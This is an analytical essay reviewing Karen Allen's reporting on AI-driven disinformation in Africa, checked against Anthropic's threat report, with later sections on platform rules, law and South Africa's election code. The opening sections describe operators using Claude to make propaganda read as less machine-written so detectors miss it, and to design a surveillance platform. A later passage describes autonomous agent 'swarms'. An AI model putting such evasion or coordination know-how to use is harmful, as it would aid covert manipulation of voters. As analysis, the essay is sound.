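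The coordinator in Bangui used Claude to write scripts and posts and to make them sound less machine-written. Allen says such editing makes material harder to detect "even by defensive AI systems", but Anthropic didn't test this here. The coordinator also had Claude draft contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and criteria for scoring employees' articles. The people running the operation scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep and which to dismiss. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. The coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

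The Democratic Republic of Congo was a target of the fake news network, along with the United States, Brazil and France. Allen says instead that the country "was part of a network to produce fabricated news". Her figure of 318 articles is correct, but that was under 4 per cent of the French agency's output, which was at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The Congolese articles appeared on some of the agency's roughly 70 fake news sites and typically took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025 several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another. Anthropic suspects that a client with a stake in the conflict was paying, but couldn't identify one.

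Allen also quotes a passage from the Kenyan case, about Claude refining "batches of 50 pre-drafted topics and tweets", as if it concerned the Congolese articles. The Kenyan operator praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. Allen correctly describes this as astroturfing of a kind already familiar in Kenya, but she also says that Claude helped to plan campaigns and choose targets there. According to Anthropic, the operator had already decided on the messages and mainly wanted volume and a natural tone. The operator used the same template to promote shops, much as the product influencers of 2022 had moved between merchandise and politics.

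The case in Mali concerns surveillance, so the table omits it. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Allen writes that Claude "was used to target and profile opposition figures". Anthropic says in its overview that Claude designed the software but did not analyse the dossiers, and that the finished platform runs on other AI models on local computers. Allen's reading is understandable, because according to one sentence in the case study the consultant "directed Claude to generate intelligence dossiers". But Anthropic gives no example of an opposition figure whom Claude profiled. It also admits that banning the consultant's account did not stop the platform.

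Each of these differences makes the operation, or Claude's part in it, look larger than Anthropic described. They don't refute Allen's point about scale, but Anthropic's report is the better source for details of the African cases.

### Russia and other foreign sponsors

Allen calls Russia "a key player" in these campaigns, and the evidence supports her. The Bangui operation had the widest reach of the rated African cases. Its attribution doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, because All Eyes on Wagner supplied the first tip and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic linked the coordinator to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which it says probably came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023. In a separate case, a post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched text from Claude exactly, which establishes where the post came from, but Anthropic couldn't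 tell how much of the outlet's work used AI.

Allen and Nehring gave Russia special attention because it ran large, well-documented campaigns and used African resentment of colonialism, whereas China concentrated on acquiring media companies and on trade. They noted that few researchers had studied the AI component of Russia's African campaigns. Drawing mostly on European cases and leaked documents, they called Russian use of generative AI "erratic and unsystematic" and judged that operators were still experimenting, often with American products such as ChatGPT. The Bangui office looks less experimental, since it worked every day from reusable templates, but one office isn't enough to show that Russia has since developed a general strategy.

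Other reporting supports this but is weaker evidence. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet and so an interested party, reports that OpenAI found Russian operators using ChatGPT to write for African audiences. One article praised Russia's presence in the Central African Republic, and another text accused the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall of using its South African subsidiary to get round export controls. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says that such operators typically combine AI with older tools, including websites and social media accounts.

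The Ugandan evidence is weaker still. Allen reports "limited but persistent" activity by accounts aligned with Russia or with Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement. "Aligned" describes what an account posts and doesn't identify its sponsor. Some of the foreign accounts or their proxies hijacked election hashtags to spread AI-made images and anti-Western messages. After the vote, false stories circulated that African soldiers were being drafted to fight in the US war with Iran. Recruiters had tricked some Kenyans and South Africans into joining the Russia-Ukraine war, which may have made the stories easier to believe. Allen concludes that the foreign accounts played a marginal role and made no concerted attempt to swing the election.

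Anthropic linked the campaign on Sudan to officials of the United Arab Emirates. United Nations (UN) human rights experts had criticised the Emirates' conduct in the war there. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled files on those experts. It also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in one part of its report that the testimony was delivered, but in the case study it says it can't confirm that any of it reached the intended audience.

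### Whether scale brings influence

The operation with the highest rating spread its content by radio. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 36 per cent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, against 74 per cent worldwide. Radio was still the most widely used news source across 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025. In Bangui, AI reduced the work of running a station that already had listeners. The French agency produced thousands of articles for sites with no established readership, and most drew little visible engagement.

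Anthropic's sample may understate what such campaigns can do. The company bans accounts when it finds them, so some operations may have failed because it stopped them early. But that only partly explains the French network's results, since the network had been publishing for at least several months. Anthropic also sees only people who use Claude, and it can't directly follow their content once it leaves the platform.

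Low direct reach might also understate a campaign's influence. Schroeder and colleagues note that the Africans who are online include many journalists, civil servants and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio talk shows and everyday conversation. A fabricated claim could reach people offline this way, with no sign of where it came from. The concern is reasonable, but their paper discusses possible future risks and doesn't test how often this happens.

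They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous "swarms" are running influence operations at scale. By a swarm they mean a group of AI agents that keep their own identities over time, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. They place AI-enabled campaigns on four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of fake personas that post coordinated content.
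3. Agents adjust messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

The Kenyan operation fits the first level, and the French network roughly fits the second. None of the African cases clearly reaches the third. Schroeder and colleagues expect campaigns that combine people and AI to be the more immediate danger, because local operators supply trusted accounts, cultural knowledge and fluent language. AI models still perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes automated campaigns in those languages harder to run but also weakens the software platforms use to detect them.

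Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Producing text at lower cost does not by itself help a campaign with the first step, because people still have to see the articles.

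AI can be very effective at the second step. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. But the participants had already agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign has to find its own audience.

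These experiments weren't about African elections, and the campaigns Allen describes mostly used posts and articles, not conversations. It is unknown whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. They may also work by making an opinion look popular or by encouraging people who already agree to act on it. Encouraging people to act is the greater worry in South Africa, where a small number of people can cause violence.

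In Uganda nearly 48 points separated the two main candidates, so a small shift in opinion would not have changed the result. Kenya's 2022 margin was less than two points, so a small effect could matter there in 2027, but only if a campaign reached a large share of voters and changed their votes as well as their opinions. The Kenyan operation that Anthropic found did not reach a large share of voters.

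## What Allen asks of platforms and governments

Most online campaigns reach the public through a few large platforms, so Allen addresses her requests mainly to the companies that own them and the governments that might regulate them. The KAS study contains her most detailed set of requests. Her later articles deal more with why such requests are hard to enforce.

### Platform rules on AI content

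When the study came out in January 2025, Meta, YouTube and TikTok all required users to label AI content that might mislead people. TikTok supplied ready-made labels, and YouTube let people request the removal of AI videos that imitated them. X required labels on manipulated media but had no specific rule on AI disinformation. Allen and Nehring found that WhatsApp and Telegram had no AI rules, although WhatsApp is the most popular platform in most African countries.

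These rules rely on people to label their own posts, which someone trying to deceive voters won't do. Allen and Nehring report that users who broke the rules rarely faced a penalty, that platforms didn't check for AI content as it was uploaded, and that anyone could easily remove a watermark. Meta also added labels itself when it detected standard markers in an image file. Allen and Nehring doubt that this works well in Africa, because there is little African training data. That shortage could weaken software that judges what a picture shows, but it shouldn't affect the detection of markers, which are the same wherever the picture comes from.

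Platforms have ignored their own rules on other content too. The Legal Resources Centre, a South African human rights organisation, submitted test adverts containing violent hate speech against women journalists, and Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok approved them.

The clearest changes since January 2025 have been in moderation. That month Meta announced it would end fact-checking by outside organisations, starting in the United States, and rely on notes written by users. In March, Allen warned in an Institute for Security Studies article that content warnings based on the work of groups such as Africa Check "could become history". YouTube and X have also cut their moderation teams and turned to users, according to the institute's unsigned article *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*. User notes need volunteers who know the language and local politics, and there may be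 few of them in a small local election.

Some platforms let trusted partners escalate complaints, but William Bird, director of Media Monitoring Africa (now Moxii Africa), told the Institute for Security Studies that resistance inside the companies can prevent a decisive response.

### African law

Few African laws deal with AI disinformation directly. Allen and Nehring point to cybercrime laws in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, which cover offences such as forgery, fraud and identity theft. A prosecutor could use these laws against someone who clones a politician's voice to steal money, but the laws are poorly suited to prosecuting an influencer who posts misleading material for a party. South Africa has been slow to implement its law because officials lack training and technical knowledge. The African Union's AI strategy concentrates on economic development and gives little guidance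 on responsible use.

The study is less reliable on treaties. The Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, needed 15 ratifications and came into force in June 2023, but the study says that it needs 28 to come into force. The study also describes a United Nations cybercrime treaty as still under negotiation, although the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024.

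The study's account of the European Union's AI Act has a similar problem. It suggests that companies can be fined €35 million or 7 per cent of their global revenue for failing to label AI content. Those maximums apply to banned uses of AI, and the limits for labelling breaches are €15 million or 3 per cent. African lawmakers who follow the study's advice to learn from Europe should check the European texts first.

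### Countermeasures and recommendations

Allen and Nehring list 22 measures against disinformation in general and rate how intrusive each one is. Censorship and sanctions rank high, platform regulation and fact-checking fall in the middle, and education ranks low. They think the difficulty is combining the existing measures, paying for them and enforcing them without restricting free speech, and they see no great need for new ideas.

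They add further measures for AI, including having AI companies store and review users' prompts, under strict privacy rules, to identify professional disinformation operators. They say this seems inevitable. It would be risky in a country where the security services could demand the records and use them to look for critics. They also expect labels to lose their value once most online content is at least partly AI-made. Readers would then learn little from knowing that someone had used AI, and would need to know how.

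Allen and Nehring consider prebunking the most realistic measure for African countries in the short to medium term. Prebunking means showing people a manipulation technique before they encounter it in a real campaign. A government or charity can do this without a platform's cooperation. But Allen and Nehring support it with general psychological research rather than results from an African election. Justin Arenstein, the founder of Code for Africa, argues for more attention to the supply of disinformation, including control of platforms, and for treating disinformation as organised crime.

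The study ends with recommendations to six groups.

| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Media, influencers and content creators | Include AI in digital-literacy campaigns and use examples from the most popular platforms |
| Politicians and lawmakers | Pass laws that officials can implement quickly, push for access to platform data and agree common African positions on AI |
| Technology companies | Work with researchers and journalists to improve safeguards on African topics, and open platform data to researchers |
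| Researchers | Learn more about African history and society, and avoid assuming foreign interference |
| Educators | Teach media, cyber and AI literacy, with good and bad examples of AI use |
| The public and civil society | Treat AI as both an opportunity and a threat, and create places where people can find current information |

Data access is the most useful of these, because without it nobody can tell whether the other measures work. Allen and Nehring want the law to require it. A common negotiating position would help African states get it, but Allen and Nehring doubt that all 55 African Union members could agree on one and suggest starting with groups of like-minded states. Much of the rest would suit almost any country. The study doesn't rank its recommendations or estimate their cost.

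### Holding companies to account

Russian military recruitment, the subject of Allen's October 2026 article, is a good test of what African states can do about platforms. The summary on her Institute for Security Studies author page calls the effort "an uphill battle". Investigators from Code for Africa and its partners had found 289 websites, fake domains and social media profiles that lured men from Africa and elsewhere into Russia's war against Ukraine, some by advertising construction work or film roles. According to allAfrica's *Russia's Military Recruitment Networks Exploit Western Tech Platforms* (2026), media reports suggest that Russia has recruited more than 3,000 Africans from four countries, and that about one in five of those identified have died.

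The sites and profiles originated in Russia and Belarus but ran on Western servers, and the recruiters advertised through companies such as Meta, TikTok and Google. The investigators believe the recruiters are a mixture of Russian companies and freelancers from other countries. Material that Meta removed often reappeared quickly, and the investigators say the recruiters used AI to build replacement sites and invent personas. The investigators want platforms to examine billing records, which could identify who paid for the adverts.

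Arenstein points out that every country already has laws against fraud and human trafficking. Kenya has prosecuted recruiters inside the country, charging the head of one firm over 22 Kenyans whom police rescued near Nairobi. It is harder to bring a case against a platform based abroad. Tina Power, a South African lawyer, told Allen that questions of jurisdiction and enforcement complicate such cases but "are not insurmountable". Allen suspects that governments also lack political will, especially those wary of offending Russia. If states struggle to act against plainly criminal conduct, they will find it even harder to act against misleading election posts, many of which are legal.

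Allen has also asked for action that doesn't depend on the courts. Less than six months before South Africa's November 2026 local elections, she called for greater vigilance by platforms and the public, which her author page describes as "vital". In March 2025 she urged African leaders and their European allies to lobby technology companies together, and suggested training civil servants, journalists and charities so they don't spread disinformation by accident. But she thought the prospects for regulation were "increasingly shaky" after President Trump issued an order against government censorship of social media.

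Allen wants South Africa and its established media to learn from the EU AI Act, which she calls "world-first legislation". In *Why the EU's new AI law matters for South African newsrooms*, published by the Institute for Security Studies, she explains that the Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026. She cites a Centre for Information Integrity in Africa study that found few South African newsrooms had clear AI policies and some journalists suspected colleagues of secretly using AI. The Press Council's 2023 guidance recommends human checks and openness about AI, but it isn't binding.

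The European law doesn't require publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption fits Allen's argument well, and a newsroom code could copy it without waiting for Parliament. It would do little about deepfakes directly because, as Allen notes, most fake AI content in South Africa has appeared on social media and not in broadcast news. But it would protect the credibility of the journalists who expose the fakes. In *AI and Africa's counterfeit journalists* (April 2025), Allen had already called for AI training in newsrooms and public campaigns for professional journalism.

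Allen urged South Africa to take over from Brazil the issue of information integrity, which covers the accuracy and reliability of information, along with freedom of expression and an independent press. Brazil made it a priority when it led the G20, the group of major economies, in 2024. By July 2025, under South Africa's presidency, campaigners could point to only one high-level presentation on deepfakes, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa needs a voice on information integrity and media freedom*. Bird wanted the subject to have a permanent place in the G20's work. That would have produced declarations, which platforms can ignore, but it might have helped African states form the common position that the KAS study recommends.

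### Sharing threat intelligence

In her article on Anthropic's threat report, Allen argued that better detection requires AI companies and platforms to exchange intelligence with governments. The companies can see accounts, payments and prompts that governments can't, while officials may know about local organisations that the companies have never heard of. She cited South Africa as an example of failure. Its government promised a Cybersecurity Co-ordination Centre about a decade ago, as part of its national cybersecurity policy, and still hasn't created it. Banks and government departments may exchange warnings informally, but systematic sharing is slow. Meanwhile, the private sector has led the creation of an Africa Cybersecurity Center of Excellence.

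The case for such a centre is strongest for cyberattacks, where a bank can pass on details of malicious software without revealing anyone's opinions. Sharing a list of accounts suspected of political manipulation is more sensitive, because some will belong to ordinary citizens. The Central African case in Anthropic's report suggests that the partner doesn't have to be a government, since the first tip came from independent investigators. In Mali, the state was the customer for the surveillance platform that a consultant built with Claude. A South African centre would need rules on what it could pass to the security services, and Allen's article doesn't discuss them.

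### Uganda's internet shutdown

Allen objects most clearly to blunt state action in her article on the internet shutdown during Uganda's January 2026 election. The communications regulator ordered the shutdown but exempted essential services such as healthcare and banking. It lasted four days and five hours, according to the Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026). The authorities continued to restrict social media afterwards. Measurements by OONI, a project that tracks internet censorship, indicate that networks were blocking WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X (*Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election*, 2026).

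The regulator said that security bodies had recommended the shutdown to limit disinformation, reduce the risk of electoral fraud and prevent incitement to violence. The concern about disinformation had some basis, since Allen found that all sides appeared to have spread inauthentic material, and a false report of a killing can provoke violence before anyone corrects it.

But the shutdown also blocked corrections to false information. Editors told Allen that they couldn't use their digital platforms to inform voters when electronic voting machines failed, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?*. Radio stations stayed on air but struggled to check reports of shootings and abductions. When a rumour spread that police had kidnapped Bobi Wine, reporters could confirm only that officers had gone to his home. AI footage that got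 round the shutdown appeared to show a helicopter above the house. The electoral commission issued its warnings about false content days after the results.

allAfrica's *Opposition Fears Digital Blackout As Uganda Tightens Grip On Internet* (2026), published on the day the shutdown began, reports that the head of the regulator had dismissed a notice of an indefinite blackout as "fake news". That notice also covered mobile money, so his denial may have been narrowly accurate. But CIO Africa's *Uganda's temporary internet shutdown ahead of 2026 elections* recounts that the authorities had denied any plan to suspend the internet. The Ugandan researcher Juliet Nanfuka told Allen that such reversals undermine faith in all institutions.

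Allen is right to say only that the shutdown "may have increased" mistrust, since she interviewed editors and a researcher, and nobody appears to have surveyed public trust before and after. There is better evidence that the shutdown obstructed reporting. Six journalists also describe working through it, under surveillance and the threat of arrest, in the Reuters Institute's *How Ugandan reporters managed to cover the latest election*. Human rights lawyers have challenged the shutdown in the High Court, and Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) called it a violation of rights.

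She had made a similar argument about Nigeria's 2021 ban on Twitter, which the information ministry announced on Twitter. Olojo and Allen wrote in *Social media and the state* that such a ban deprives a government, as well as its citizens, of a way to communicate.

Governments can also spread disinformation themselves. Uganda banned Facebook in 2021 after the company suspended inauthentic government accounts. Allen and Nehring note that Africans expect the state to lead the fight against AI disinformation "despite evidence that the state itself is a major spreader". The unsigned article on strongmen describes hundreds of fake clips promoting Burkina Faso's military leader, Ibrahim Traoré, whose government has abolished the electoral commission. It adds that autocrats can use laws against foreign interference to silence domestic critics.

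Allen argues that platforms may encourage digital authoritarianism when they fail to engage with governments' complaints. But a platform that promptly obeyed every government would also remove legitimate criticism, so her request that platforms engage makes more sense where an independent body examines the complaints first.

### South Africa's disinformation code

South Africa's Electoral Commission is such a body. It gazetted a disinformation code on 4 September 2026, two months before the local elections. Adivhaho Ramaite, another ISS writer, explains the code in allAfrica's *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). Parties and candidates must verify information before they share it, and they must label political advertising and AI-generated content. If they publish something false or misleading, they have 36 hours to correct and retract it.

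The commission's chairperson says a breach has the same legal consequences as breaking the main electoral code of conduct. Sanctions under South African electoral law range from a formal warning to fines and, in serious cases, the loss of a candidacy. Anyone can complain through the Real411 website, as in 2024. Real411 assesses election complaints and sends its findings to the commission, which decides what to do, according to Moxii Africa's *New rules to stop politicians from spreading lies in South Africa*. This means that neither the government nor the parties make the first assessment.

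The code would have applied most easily to party figures who shared content openly, as Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla did when she posted the fake Trump video in 2024. It would be harder to apply to paid influencers. Ramaite says the code extends responsibility to the wider networks that circulate political content, but the commission would still have to connect an influencer to a party, and influencers in Kenya worked without signed contracts. The deadline would also let a party post a deepfake on the eve of the vote, correct it after the polls closed and still comply.

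In October, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok joined the commission and Moxii Africa in a separate, voluntary partnership, similar to one in 2024. In *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*, Mzekandaba (2026) quotes the commission's chief electoral officer as saying the partnership would allow "instantaneous remedial action". X, where Allen and le Roux found much of the coordinated activity of 2024, is not among the partners listed.

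Ramaite calls the code "a vital step" and wants platforms to do more. She also cites a commission survey in which the share of respondents confident they could recognise fake news fell from 62 per cent in 2023 to 52 per cent in 2025/26. She treats this fall as a reason for the code, but people may have become more realistic about how hard fake news is to recognise. A more worrying figure is that only 18 per cent regularly check election information before liking or sharing it.

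There is little evidence so far from the vote on 4 November. Monitors found AI-generated videos and posts during the campaign, and the commission received more than 700 disinformation complaints before the polls, according to a headline carried by Moxii Africa. Real411 received about 250 in 2024, but the increase may be partly because more people knew where to complain. The total doesn't show how many complaints involved AI or how many the commission upheld. Nothing seems to have been published yet about any penalty under the code or how often parties met the 36-hour deadline.
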